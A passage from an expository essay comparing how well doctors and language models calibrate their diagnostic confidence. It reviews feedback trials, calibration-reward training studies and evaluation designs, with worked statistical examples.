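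A better test would delete the decisive finding from a vignette, leave the answer options unchanged, and check that accuracy falls. "Insufficient information" would then be a reasonable choice, and confidence that stayed the same would be a mistake. The evaluator should also count how often the model chooses "insufficient information" when the case is complete, since a model that always abstains would get every incomplete case right.

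### Tests with prices

Abstaining ends the case, but a doctor who is unsure usually looks for more information. An evaluator could test whether a model does the same by giving it a patient's history and a list of tests with prices. The model can buy any number of tests, one at a time, before naming a diagnosis. A wrong diagnosis loses the model 100 points.

With known test accuracies, the evaluator can calculate what each test is worth. Return to the patient with a 60% chance of appendicitis, for whom a scan would move the estimate to 95% or 10%. Without the scan, the best choice is to diagnose appendicitis, which will be wrong 40% of the time and so costs 40 points on average. For the estimates to fit together, the scan must be positive with a probability of (0.60 − 0.10)/(0.95 − 0.10), or about 59%. The expected cost after the scan is then

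$$100\,(0.59\times 0.05+0.41\times 0.10)\approx 7$$

The scan would raise the model's expected score by about 33 points before any deduction for ordering it, so the model should order it if the deduction is 20 points and decline if it is 40. The other patient with a 60% chance had already had every available test, so the model has nothing useful to order. An evaluation of abstention can't distinguish between these two patients.

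Deducting points for tests would also show whether stated confidence guides behaviour. The evaluator can raise the deduction for the scan until the model stops ordering it. If the model states that it is 60% sure and that the scan would settle the diagnosis, but won't give up even 5 points for it, it isn't acting on those statements. If it gives up as many points for a useless repeat test as for the scan, it is responding to doubt in general without accounting for what the test could change.

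Meyer and colleagues let their internists request tests for free, so nobody can tell how many requests would have been right. If each test has a price in points, an evaluator can compare the total points a model loses with the totals for making the best possible choices, buying no tests, and buying every test. For the first patient, a model that orders all ten tests at 5 points each spends 50 points, which is more than the 40 it would lose on average by diagnosing appendicitis without any test.

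## Does feedback improve calibration, and how would one tell?

A doctor who acts on her confidence needs to know how far she can trust it, but she rarely finds out in ordinary practice. A misdiagnosed patient may go elsewhere, and Aiyer and colleagues note that clinicians who hear nothing can carry on as if they had been right. Three Dutch trials tested whether telling doctors how they did improves their calibration.

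### Easy cases and a score that rewards certainty

In *The Effect of Performance Standards and Medical Experience on Diagnostic Calibration Accuracy*, Nederhand, Tabbers and colleagues (2018) gave six short cases to 42 medical specialists and 43 second-year medical students. After each of the first three cases, about half the participants read the correct diagnosis, such as shingles, and the others answered a question about how familiar the case was. Everyone then diagnosed the last three cases, which included kidney stones and bleeding inside the skull, without feedback.

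Participants rated their confidence from 1 to 10. The researchers converted ratings of 1–3 to 0, 4–7 to 0.5 and 8–10 to 1, and scored the accuracy of each diagnosis as 0, 0.5 or 1. The calibration error was the average distance between the two numbers, with 0 being perfect. On the new cases, the feedback group had an error of 0.18 and the control group 0.26, a difference that only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.049). Both groups were equally accurate at diagnosis, with an average score of 0.79 over the six cases.

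This measure of error makes the result hard to interpret, because it rewards certainty more than honesty. If an answer has a chance $p$ of being right and the doctor's confidence is $f$, the expected error is

$$p(1-f)+(1-p)f$$

For any given $p$, this is a straight line in $f$, so the lowest error is at one end of the scale. A doctor who is right 79% of the time would have an error of 0.33 if she said 79% every time, but 0.21 if she said 100%. A group that became surer of everything after three easy cases would therefore seem better calibrated. If the new cases were about as easy as the whole set, saying 100% every time would have cut the control group's error from 0.26 to 0.21, more than half the improvement Nederhand and colleagues found.

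### Harder cases

In *Improving medical residents' self-assessment of their diagnostic accuracy*, Kuhn, van den Berg and colleagues (2021) tried the same kind of feedback on harder cases. They gave 12 written cases to 69 first-year general practice residents. One patient had back pain from a spinal infection, and another had a trembling hand from multiple sclerosis. After each case, half of the residents saw the correct diagnosis beside their own and had to compare the two.

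| | No feedback | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| Bias | +0.22 | +0.15 |
| Calibration error | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| Confidence when right (1–9) | 6.49 | 5.90 |
| Confidence when wrong (1–9) | 5.30 | 5.11 |

Neither bias nor calibration error differed significantly between the groups. But on the cases they got right, residents who received feedback were more underconfident than the control group, with a bias of −0.35 compared with −0.25 (p = 0.013). Their confidence was 0.59 points lower than the control group's on right answers and 0.19 points lower on wrong ones. The gap in confidence between right and wrong answers was 0.79 points with feedback and 1.19 without it. If these differences are real, feedback brought average confidence closer to accuracy but made the ratings less useful for finding errors.

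That last step is uncertain. Kuhn and colleagues looked at right and wrong answers separately only after seeing the main results. They found a significant difference on right answers but not on wrong ones, which doesn't show that the two differences differ from each other.

The researchers think the residents became more cautious about every later case because they had seen their own mistakes. They suspect something similar happened in the earlier trial, where participants may have adjusted their general confidence to match their good results and kept it there. If so, the trials don't conflict. Feedback would raise confidence after easy cases and lower it after hard ones, but doctors in neither trial would have learned to recognize which of their diagnoses were wrong.

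### Did the interns learn about themselves or about X-rays?

Staal, Katarya and colleagues (2023) recruited 125 Dutch medical interns for *Impact of performance and information feedback on medical interns' confidence–accuracy calibration*, and 116 finished. The interns diagnosed 20 chest X-rays in a practice round and 10 new ones in a test round without feedback. They chose each diagnosis from a list of five: collapsed lung tissue, fluid around the lung, air around the lung, a tumour, or nothing abnormal.

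During practice, one group received no feedback. Another found out only whether each answer was right (performance feedback). The rest received the correct diagnosis and an explanation of how to recognize it (information feedback). The table shows the results of the test round. Confidence is the average rating from 0 to 10, multiplied by ten, and bias is confidence minus accuracy.

| | No feedback | Performance feedback | Information feedback |
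|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 49% | 65% | 68% |
| Confidence | 57.4% | 63.8% | 63.9% |
| Bias | +8 points | −1 point | −4 points |
| R² | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.19 |

Staal and colleagues conclude from the rising R² that both kinds of feedback improved calibration. The bias also moved closer to zero, but only because accuracy was 16 to 19 points higher with feedback while confidence was 6 or 7 points higher. The interns in the control group were overconfident, so if feedback had corrected overconfidence without teaching interns anything about X-rays, confidence would have been lower with feedback. Instead it was higher, which was reasonable because the interns who received feedback had become better at the task.

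The interns had a good chance to improve, because the same five diagnoses appeared in both rounds and each intern had practised on four X-rays of each one. Staal and colleagues say it is unclear whether the interns got better at estimating their confidence or just became more accurate.

R² measures how closely the points on a graph of confidence against accuracy follow a straight line. Like the correlations that Ren and colleagues reported for models, it can be high even when confidence is far above accuracy, so it doesn't settle whether feedback improves calibration.

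The two measures also rank the two kinds of feedback differently. Information feedback has the higher R² (0.19 versus 0.05), while performance feedback has the bias nearer zero (−1 versus −4). Neither difference is strong evidence that one kind worked better. The 95% confidence intervals for accuracy are about ±7 points in both feedback groups, so the two biases are indistinguishable. If each point on the graph is one intern, the R² values correspond to correlations of 0.44 and 0.22. In groups of about 40, chance alone would produce a difference that large more than a quarter of the time.

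Staal and colleagues also report that feedback didn't improve calibration on difficult X-rays, where R² was 0.01 or 0.02 in every group. But the test round had only two difficult X-rays, so an intern's accuracy on them had to be 0%, 50% or 100%. With scores that coarse, chance would have hidden most of any real relationship between confidence and accuracy.

A better analysis would compare each intern's confidence in right answers with their confidence in wrong ones, as Kuhn and colleagues did. An intern who had learned only about X-rays would be right more often, but might be just as confident in the answers she still got wrong.

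### Considering alternatives and reflecting

Researchers have also tried to improve doctors' calibration by changing how they think through a case. According to Aiyer and colleagues, clinicians became more accurate and better calibrated when explicitly asked to consider alternative diagnoses. Prompting them to look for red flags raised their confidence on simpler cases but not their accuracy. Unguided reflection and training courses did not seem to help. Aiyer and colleagues infer that such interventions need explicit instructions.

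The evidence for that inference is thin. The result about alternatives comes from a single study of a computer tutoring system. Two studies are cited for unguided reflection, but the title of one begins "Guided reflection interventions show no effect". The other, *Effects of deliberate reflection on diagnostic accuracy, confidence and diagnostic calibration*, by Moura, Costa Filho and colleagues, tested reflection in dermatology, where doctors rely mostly on what they see. Reflection had already improved accuracy in internal medicine and general practice, so the specialty may matter as much as the instructions.

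Aiyer and colleagues also cite the trial by Kuhn and colleagues as evidence that feedback improves calibration, but that trial found no improvement. Their review is therefore useful for finding out what researchers have tried, but unreliable about what works.

### Showing a model its results

A model can receive feedback in two ways. An evaluator can put the model's earlier results into the conversation. This doesn't change the model, so any effect ends with the conversation. Or a developer can use the results in training, which changes the model and therefore affects all its later answers.

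*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested feedback within a conversation by offering models nine programming jobs, one after another. Before each job, the model estimated its chance of success and decided whether to accept. It earned a dollar if it succeeded and lost a dollar if it failed. The researchers chose the jobs so that each had a 50% chance of being one the model could do. Earlier jobs stayed in the conversation, along with the result of every job the model had accepted.

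All the models remained overconfident to the end. GPT-4.1's estimates hardly changed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell somewhat, and by the fifth job it was accepting about half of the offers, which is the right proportion. But its AUROC did not improve, so it got no better at predicting which jobs it would fail. AUROC rose slightly for most of the other models and fell for several smaller ones.

Sonnet's profits rose all the same. If a model accepts a share $h$ of the jobs it can do and a share $m$ of those it can't, its expected profit per job is

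$$\frac{h-m}{2}\ \text{dollars}$$

A model that accepts every job earns nothing on average, while one that accepts 60% of the jobs it can do and 40% of the others earns 10 cents per job. If a model's estimates already contain some information, it can move from the first pattern to the second just by becoming more cautious about every job. A general drop in confidence can therefore raise a model's earnings without improving its self-knowledge.

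Barkan and colleagues compared the first job with the ninth, so other things that build up during a conversation could also have changed the estimates. In another of their experiments, the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked through long programming tasks, before they knew whether they had succeeded. Most of the models Cash and colleagues tested also became more confident over the course of a task. The estimates in the job experiment might therefore have risen without feedback. If so, the comparison understates the effect of feedback.

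The wording of the feedback matters too. *REHEARSE* (2025) gives a model a record of 50 rounds of a quiz game, listing its answer, its confidence, the correct answer and a score for each round. It also includes a running verdict, such as "You are currently overconfident". A model could respond to that verdict by lowering all its confidence ratings, without learning anything from the individual rounds.

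In *REHEARSE*'s example, the model is 80% confident in a wrong answer, then 85% and 40% confident in two right ones. Its average confidence is 68% and its accuracy is 67%, so it is judged well calibrated after the third round. Yet it is twice as confident in the wrong answer as in one of the right ones, and the AUROC over the three rounds is 0.5.

### Rewarding honest confidence

Developers often train models by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and a program adjusts it to make rewarded answers more likely. If only correctness earns a reward, a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state its confidence $q$ with each answer, and subtracted the squared error of that confidence from the reward:

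$$R = y-(q-y)^2$$

Here $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has a chance $p$ of being right, the average reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[R]=p^2-(q-p)^2$$

The last term is zero only when $q = p$, so the model scores best when it states its true chance of being right. The remaining term, $p^2$, grows with $p$, so the model also scores higher by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Without the separate reward for correctness, a model could get a perfect score by always giving wrong answers and stating 0% confidence.

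Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions that each require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the questions. They then tested the model on new questions of this kind and on six other question sets, and compared it with a copy trained only for correctness.

| Test questions | Reward | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
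|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| HotpotQA | Correctness and confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 |
| Six other sets | Correctness only | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Six other sets | Correctness and confidence | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

Training with the new reward lowered ECE from 0.37 to 0.03, but subtracting a constant from every confidence rating would have done the same. The model trained only for correctness was wrong on 37% of the questions, and its ECE and Brier score were also 0.37, as they would be if it gave every answer 100% confidence. Subtracting 37 points from every rating would have brought its ECE to about zero and its Brier score to 0.63 × 0.37, or 0.23. The new reward brought the Brier score to 0.21, so about 85% of the improvement in that score required no information about individual answers.

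The rise in AUROC from 0.50 to 0.69 is better evidence that the model learned something about its errors, because subtracting the same amount from every rating can't produce it. This gain carried over to the other six sets, where the ECE was still 0.21. A user with questions from a new field could use the model's ratings to decide which answers to check first, but shouldn't take the percentages literally.

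On HotpotQA, two other signals were about as informative as the trained model's stated confidence. The average token probability of answers from the model trained only for correctness had an AUROC of 0.72, though it was badly calibrated. A separate model that judged those answers reached 0.66. On the six other datasets, these figures fell to 0.60 and 0.58, well below the 0.68 for stated confidence.

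Wang, Luo and colleagues had less success with a similar reward, which lowered the ECE of Qwen3-8B without raising its AUROC. One possible reason is that some of Damani and colleagues' training questions lacked a necessary paragraph, an unusually clear cue that the model had less to go on. But Damani and colleagues' reward also raised AUROC on mathematics, from 0.47 to 0.67, so missing paragraphs can't be the whole explanation.

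Better calibration can come with less accurate answers. In the mathematics experiment, Damani and colleagues first trained one version of the model on examples of reasoning about uncertainty. On question sets from other fields, this version had the lowest ECE of all the versions, at 0.18, but its accuracy was 43.8%, compared with 52.5% for the version trained only for correctness.

### Training confidence without changing the answers

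Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by training each model on its own answers, right or wrong. They measured how often the model's repeated answers to each training question agreed, then checked how accurate answers with that level of agreement were. If answers that came up eight times out of ten were right 60% of the time, the model learned to give such answers with about 60% confidence.

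GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy hardly changed, so any improvement came from its confidence. The table shows its results after training on three question sets together.

| Test questions | AUROC before | AUROC after | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Same sets as in training** | | | | |
| Academic subjects | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.04 |
| School mathematics | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.06 |
| Trivia | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.42 | 0.08 |
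| **New sets** | | | | |
| Medicine (MetaMedQA) | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| Law | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Common misconceptions | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.10 | 0.18 |

The gains were much smaller on new question sets. On questions about common misconceptions, AUROC improved but ECE got worse, so the model became better at spotting its weak answers even though its stated confidence matched its accuracy less closely. An evaluator who tested only questions like those in training would have missed this.

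In another experiment, Steyvers and colleagues trained the model to report the raw rate of agreement between its repeated answers, without converting it to accuracy. AUROC barely changed, but ECE on the training sets was between 0.23 and 0.40. The conversion therefore set the general level of confidence, while the agreement rate indicated which answers were likely to be wrong.

They also had the model choose which of two questions it was more likely to answer correctly. Training it to rate single answers did not improve these choices, nor did training it on the choices improve its ratings. If either kind of training had improved a general ability to judge its own accuracy, the model should have done better at both tasks. Training on both tasks together raised AUROC on the medical questions to 0.79. But with Llama-3.1-70B, the combined training produced slightly worse choices than training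 on choices alone.

### Rewarding agreement with oneself

In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) mainly wanted a model's stated confidence to match how consistently it gives the same answer, rather than its accuracy. They call this property faithful calibration. A model that answers "Paris" in seven runs out of ten should say that it is 70% sure, whether or not Paris is right.

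The "metacognitive feedback" comes from a second judgment. During training, the model estimates what share of its stated confidence ratings, one per sentence, are faithful in this sense. If $F$ is that estimate and $F^*$ the true share, the quality of the estimate is

$$Z = 1-(F-F^*)^2$$

When a response is more faithful than the model's other attempts at the same question, the program multiplies the faithfulness part of the learning signal by $1+Z$, where $Z$ ranges from 0 for the worst possible self-estimate to 1 for a perfect one.

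The researchers trained the models on 2,000 factual questions from one set and tested them on ten sets. On a scale from 0 to 1, the faithfulness of Llama-3.1-8B rose from 0.60 to 0.84, while standard training, which was the same but without self-estimates, raised it to 0.77. The faithfulness of Qwen3-8B rose from 0.54 to 0.83, while standard training lowered it slightly to 0.51. The paper's headline gain of up to 63% over standard training comes from Qwen, and the gain for Llama was 9%.

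Faithfulness doesn't guarantee calibration. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time with complete stated confidence is perfectly faithful. In Steyvers and colleagues' version with raw agreement rates, stated confidence still far exceeded accuracy.

The training rewards included accuracy and ordinary calibration as secondary goals, with mixed results. The researchers used the Brier score to compare the models' agreement rates with their correctness. Adding self-estimates to the training improved this score for Qwen, from 0.26 to 0.19, but worsened it for Llama, from 0.20 to 0.26.

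### Controls for a trial on models

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether showing a medical model its results on 50 practice cases improves its calibration on 1,000 new ones. The trial should separate accuracy from confidence. The evaluator can collect the model's answers to the new cases before giving any feedback, then show it those same answers in every condition and ask only for confidence ratings. Accuracy is then the same in every condition, so better diagnosis can't complicate the results as it does in the X-ray trial. In a separate run, the model can answer the new cases again after feedback to show whether its answers improve.

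The control condition should contain the same 50 practice cases and the model's answers to them, but no feedback. This separates the effect of feedback from that of a longer conversation.

A false-feedback condition tests whether the content of the feedback matters. The evaluator keeps the same number of "right" and "wrong" labels but assigns them to the practice answers at random. A model that adjusts only its general confidence will respond to these labels much as it does to the true ones, because the overall score is the same. A model that learns which kinds of answer tend to be wrong will do better with true labels. The feedback should not include the correct diagnoses, because they could reveal that the labels are false. In another version, the evaluator tells a model that scored 70% that it scored 30%, and measures how much its confidence changes.

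The baseline is a uniform shift, which requires no feedback to the model. The evaluator measures the model's bias on the practice cases and subtracts it from every confidence rating in the control condition. In the invented results below, the model is right on 70% of the new cases and was overconfident by 21 points on the practice cases.

| Condition | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | Bias | Brier score |
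|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 92% | 88% | +21 points | 0.24 |
| Uniform shift | 71% | 67% | 0 | 0.19 |
| Random labels | 73% | 69% | +2 points | 0.19 |
| True feedback | 82% | 58% | +5 points | 0.12 |

True feedback leaves the most bias of the three remedies, but it is the only one that widens the gap in confidence between right and wrong answers, from 4 points to 24. If it had produced the same numbers as the random labels, the developer could have just subtracted 21 points instead.

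The cases should also vary in difficulty. Michael and colleagues found overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on the easiest ones, and no single shift in confidence can correct both. If the cases are equally difficult, a single shift may work so well that feedback has little room to improve on it.

Some of the new cases should come from specialties not in the practice set. A model that did badly on heart disease may also lower its confidence on skin disease, where it might already have been underconfident. The evaluator should report bias and AUROC separately for familiar and unfamiliar specialties, since a general drop in confidence could help in one and harm in the other.

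A trial of training needs the same comparisons. The model that Damani and colleagues trained only for correctness is already a control that received no feedback on confidence. To give false feedback, a developer using Steyvers and colleagues' method could shuffle the target percentages among the training questions. The model would still learn to use a wider and lower range of numbers, but they would be unrelated to its chance of being right.

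## Where does the comparison between doctors and models break down?

The tests described so far treat a language model as if it were a doctor. Some differences between the two make the scores wrong, so the design has to change. Others leave the scores correct but mean they need a different explanation from a doctor's scores, and a few cause neither problem.

### Do the scores require a shared mechanism?

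Bias, AUROC and the Brier score use only a subject's confidence and whether each answer was right, so they work the same way whatever produced the confidence. Animal researchers rely on this. Steyvers and Peters cite experiments in which rats showed confidence in a choice by how long they would wait for a food reward. The waiting times followed the same patterns as the confidence reports of people and monkeys, and researchers could make that comparison without assuming that rats think like people.

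Steyvers and Peters find that people and models both tend to be overconfident when given the same task, and that their confidence can be about equally good at separating right answers from wrong ones. They also find that models translate words such as "likely" into percentages much as people do.

Doctors and models differ mostly in how their confidence arises. Psychologists think people form a second representation that evaluates the one behind their answer. A model may not do this unless a prompt asks for it. Models are also worse than people at separating their own beliefs from those of a speaker they are interpreting. If the notes in a vignette say that the referring doctor is certain of pneumonia, a model's 90% confidence may partly reflect that doctor's certainty. An evaluator can check for this by changing only that sentence.

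Whether doctors and models share a mechanism matters more for predicting results beyond the test. In people, some processes behind confidence seem to serve many kinds of task, while others serve only one. Nobody knows whether models have the same mixture, so a doctor and a model with equal AUROCs on headache cases might have very different AUROCs on skin disease.

### Why doctors and models are overconfident

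*Overconfidence as a Cause of Diagnostic Error in Medicine* (Berner and Graber, 2008) argues that physicians underestimate how likely their diagnoses are to be wrong. It attributes this partly to physicians and partly to the system they work in. A blog post on the review, *Overconfident Docs Need Dose of Reality* (2008), gives an error rate of up to 15% and lists the lack of feedback after a diagnosis as an important contributor. Many clinicians accept that errors happen but can't believe their own rate is so high. Another suspected cause is premature closure, which means settling on a diagnosis before considering enough alternatives.

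*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes models' hallucinations to the way developers train and grade them. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right earns more on average than admitting ignorance. Nine of the ten popular tests examined marked answers this way.

Their remedy is to state a confidence target $t$ in the instructions and deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. As with the cost of a referral, this sets a threshold: answering pays on average only when the chance of being right is above $t$. For a target of 75%, the formula gives a penalty of 3 points. (The paper prints 2, which would suit a target of 67%.)

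Doctors sat exams too, and Kalai and colleagues note that most human tests also reward bluffing. They think people learn to express uncertainty later, from the embarrassment of being wrong in real life. But doctors often never hear about their wrong diagnoses, so the two explanations overlap in that neither the doctor nor the model faces a penalty for a confident mistake at the time.

The argument about grading explains why a model answers instead of abstaining. It explains less well why the model then says it is 95% sure, because these tests don't score the stated percentage, so exaggerating it earns nothing. Steyvers and Peters suggest that the exaggeration may also come from developers training models to give answers people prefer, since people tend to dislike answers that express uncertainty.

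These differences affect how to respond to a bad calibration score, though they don't make the score wrong. Berner and Graber suggest that doctors are overconfident because they don't learn how their patients fared, which telling them would address. Kalai and colleagues suggest that models guess because grading rewards it, which calls for different grading. An evaluator could test the grading explanation by running the same cases with and without a penalty for wrong answers, and asking the model for its confidence as a percentage both times. If the model abstains more often under the penalty but its percentages stay equally inflated, the incentive to guess explains its reluctance to abstain but not its inflated percentages.

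### Many copies and no memory

A doctor can diagnose a vignette afresh only once, but a model can do it any number of times. In *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*, Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025) gave models 100 multiple-choice medical questions 15 times each, changing the patient's age by a few days between runs. Of the 20 questions that most of the study's five physicians had missed, DeepSeek-R1 got 45% right in at least 11 of the 15 runs and another 40% right in at most 4 runs. Only 15% fell in between, so the model mostly repeated its successes and its mistakes.

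Treating each run as a separate participant would therefore make the results look far more precise than they are. If $m$ runs of the same question have a correlation of $\rho$ with each other, $n$ answers carry about as much information about average accuracy as

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With 100 questions, 15 runs and a correlation of 0.8, the 1,500 answers are worth about 123. Confidence intervals based on 1,500 would be 3.5 times too narrow. This error would spoil a study, but it is easy to avoid by averaging the runs for each question first.

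Repeated runs can also test whether a model's confidence on a single question is right. If its stated confidence before answering is 60%, an evaluator can run the question 50 times and count the correct answers. A doctor's one answer to a case is either right or wrong, so it can't show whether 60% was the right confidence for that case.

A model's score also means something different for patients because many hospitals can use copies of the same model. Hanhart and Zohar argue in *When the Algorithm Speaks First* (2026) that a radiologist's mistakes come from their own fatigue and blind spots, while a program's mistakes fall on the same kinds of patient in every hospital that uses it. Their example is the Epic Sepsis Model, a conventional prediction program that hundreds of American hospitals had installed. In an outside test, it missed 67% of patients with sepsis.

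The contrast between doctors and models is overstated, since doctors also make the same mistakes as each other. About 94% of the American internists missed the harder vignettes, so a second internist would seldom have helped with those. But a second copy of a model is an even worse source of a second opinion, because it has the same training and weak points as the first.

A deployed model may also retain nothing from one case to the next. Hanhart and Zohar point out that diagnostic programs are usually fixed once regulators clear them, so a doctor who overrules one corrects that decision without changing how the program handles later cases. Many chatbots likewise start each conversation with no record of previous ones, although some store notes about the user.

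For most designs, the model's lack of memory between conversations is an advantage. The model doesn't tire, and the order of the cases has no effect if each one has its own conversation, whereas doctors can learn from the early cases in a trial. The lack of memory is a problem only for designs that depend on experience, such as feedback trials and estimates of a total score. In those designs, the evaluator has to supply the earlier cases.

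### Self-knowledge or a sense of what looks hard?

A model's low confidence may come from detecting a gap in its own knowledge or from recognizing that the question looks hard for anyone. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting tried to tell these apart by testing 20 models, from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on six sets of questions covering general knowledge, academic subjects, law, mathematics and scientific programming. Before a model attempted each question, they asked it whether it could answer, yes or no.

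Moran and Whiting reasoned that if models' confidence reflects their own abilities, differences in confidence between two models should match differences in their accuracy. For example, on questions that Claude predicts it can answer and Gemini predicts it can't, Claude should be right more often. The researchers measured this for every pair of models with Kendall's τ, a correlation that runs from −1 to 1. The average was 0.037 on general knowledge, 0.025 on olympiad mathematics and 0.072 on an easier set of competition mathematics problems.

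Even these small correlations can arise without self-knowledge. A strong model that says yes to nearly everything will usually be both more confident and more accurate than the other model in a pair, even if it can't tell which questions it can answer. When Moran and Whiting compared only models of similar accuracy, the correlation disappeared on every set except the easier mathematics, where reasoning models had often solved the problem first. There, it came mainly from pairs of one reasoning and one non-reasoning model, and was not significant when both models were of the same type.

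Models mostly agreed on which factual questions looked hard, but differed in how hard a question had to look before they answered no. Their shared judgment of difficulty was only a rough guide to actual difficulty. On general knowledge questions, it had a correlation of 0.59 with the models' shared pattern of success overall, but only 0.23 on the questions that divided the models.

The researchers then took one or two typical models for each set and asked each model 20 times whether it could answer. The table gives AUROCs for how well the resulting confidence predicted the model's own success and how well the average yes-or-no judgment of all the models predicted it.

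| Questions | Model | Its own confidence | Average of all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| General knowledge | Claude 3 Haiku | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| Academic subjects | GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Law | Gemini Flash | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Competition mathematics | GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| Olympiad mathematics | Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Scientific programming | Llama 3.1-70B | 0.59 | 0.66 |

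The average was better in six of the seven rows and nearly tied in the seventh. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because averaging many judgments cancels out their random errors. A crowd can predict a person's success better than she can, even if she knows something about herself that the crowd doesn't. A stricter test would measure whether adding a model's own confidence to the crowd's average improves the prediction.

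The yes-or-no format also hides any self-knowledge that shows up only in degrees of confidence, because a model answers yes whether it is 55% or 95% sure. The result is therefore good evidence against strong self-knowledge in these models but doesn't rule out a weak form. This fits Ackerman's games, where a model's choices were only slightly related to its earlier success.

Doctors might not do much better on the same test. In the theory of Gigerenzer and colleagues, someone who is 91% sure that a city with a top football team is the larger one relies on a cue available to everybody. Her confidence comes from knowledge about cities, and only indirectly from knowledge about herself. A doctor has some private evidence, such as her memory of past mistakes and her awareness that a rash is outside her specialty, neurology. But the lack of feedback that Berner and Graber describe limits how much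 she can learn from those mistakes.

The French doctors' M-ratio can't show whether a doctor's confidence reflects her own chance of error or only the difficulty of the case, because it counts any confidence that tracks accuracy, whatever the source. A researcher could use the same data to find out, by averaging the other 51 doctors' confidence on each headache vignette and checking whether a doctor's own rating helps predict her errors beyond that average. Running the same analysis on 52 models would allow a direct comparison.

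Doctors in vignette studies usually rate their confidence after working through the case. Most of Moran and Whiting's analysis instead concerns confidence before an attempt, and they treat solving the problem as a way to bypass self-knowledge. To be compared with doctors, a model should also work through the case before rating its confidence.

How much a model's self-knowledge matters depends on how its confidence is used. A sense of general difficulty may be enough for choosing which answers to recheck, but it is not enough if a hospital sends each case to whichever of two models is more confident. If both models judge difficulty in the same way but one has a lower threshold for reporting confidence, that model will get every case where their reported confidence differs, whether or not it is the better model for that case.

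### Cases that are hard for doctors

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, reports the widest gap between doctors and an AI system on difficult cases. The study turned 304 published cases from the New England Journal of Medicine into simulated consultations. The doctor or AI system starts with two or three sentences about the patient, then asks questions and orders tests. A separate model with the full case file supplies the findings. Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, has one language model play a panel of five doctors, one of whom keeps a list of the three most likely diagnoses with their probabilities.

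In October 2026, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced the latest results for its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, which appeared in *Science*. MAI-DxO diagnosed 83% of the complex cases correctly, compared with 36% for physicians. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), the physicians had textbooks and online references, and physicians scored 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%. The physicians worked alone, so the results don't show how a team of specialists would have done.

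These accuracy scores don't measure whether the physicians or MAI-DxO were less confident on the cases they got wrong. But they show that the same cases can be very hard for doctors and fairly easy for an AI system, which makes a direct comparison of overconfidence misleading. If both had an average confidence of 85%, the physicians would be overconfident by 49 points and MAI-DxO by 2. The hard–easy effect alone could produce most of that difference. Giving doctors and models the same cases removes differences in subject matter, but the evaluator still needs to compare the two groups at similar accuracy or use a measure that adjusts for accuracy, such as the M-ratio.

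Kim and colleagues found a gap in the other direction. They wrote 100 questions designed to make habitual answers wrong. In one, a patient takes blood-thinning drugs, which suggests a brain bleed, but the patient has no brain. The physicians averaged 66%, while the best models of late 2024 reached 52%. The gap is weak evidence about medicine in general, since the researchers designed the questions around the models' suspected weaknesses, and the models are now two years old.

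On the 20 questions that most physicians missed, physicians scored 36%, compared with 73% on the rest. DeepSeek-R1 scored 51% on those 20, almost the same as its 52% on the whole set. With only 20 questions and five physicians, chance could explain much of this pattern, but the questions that were hardest for the doctors don't seem to have been especially hard for the model. If the model's confidence stayed level across the set, an evaluator who graded difficulty by the doctors' errors would wrongly conclude that the model ignores difficulty.

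Published cases bring a second problem because a model may have seen them in training. Memorized cases raise accuracy, but they can also make a model seem able to spot its own errors. Suppose a model has memorized 50 of 100 cases and gets them all right with 95% confidence. It gets 30 of the other 50 right, with 80% confidence on every case. Across all 100 cases, its confidence averages about 89% when it is right and 80% when it is wrong, even though its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers on the cases it hasn't memorized.

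| | All 100 cases | The 50 new cases |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 60% |
| Bias | +7.5 points | +20 points |
| AUROC | 0.81 | 0.50 |

Doctors can remember published cases, but a model may have read all of them. A model that can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones on new cases can still have a good overall AUROC, because it is more confident on cases whose answers it remembers. This difference spoils the design, and adjusting the scores can't repair it unless researchers know which cases the model has seen.

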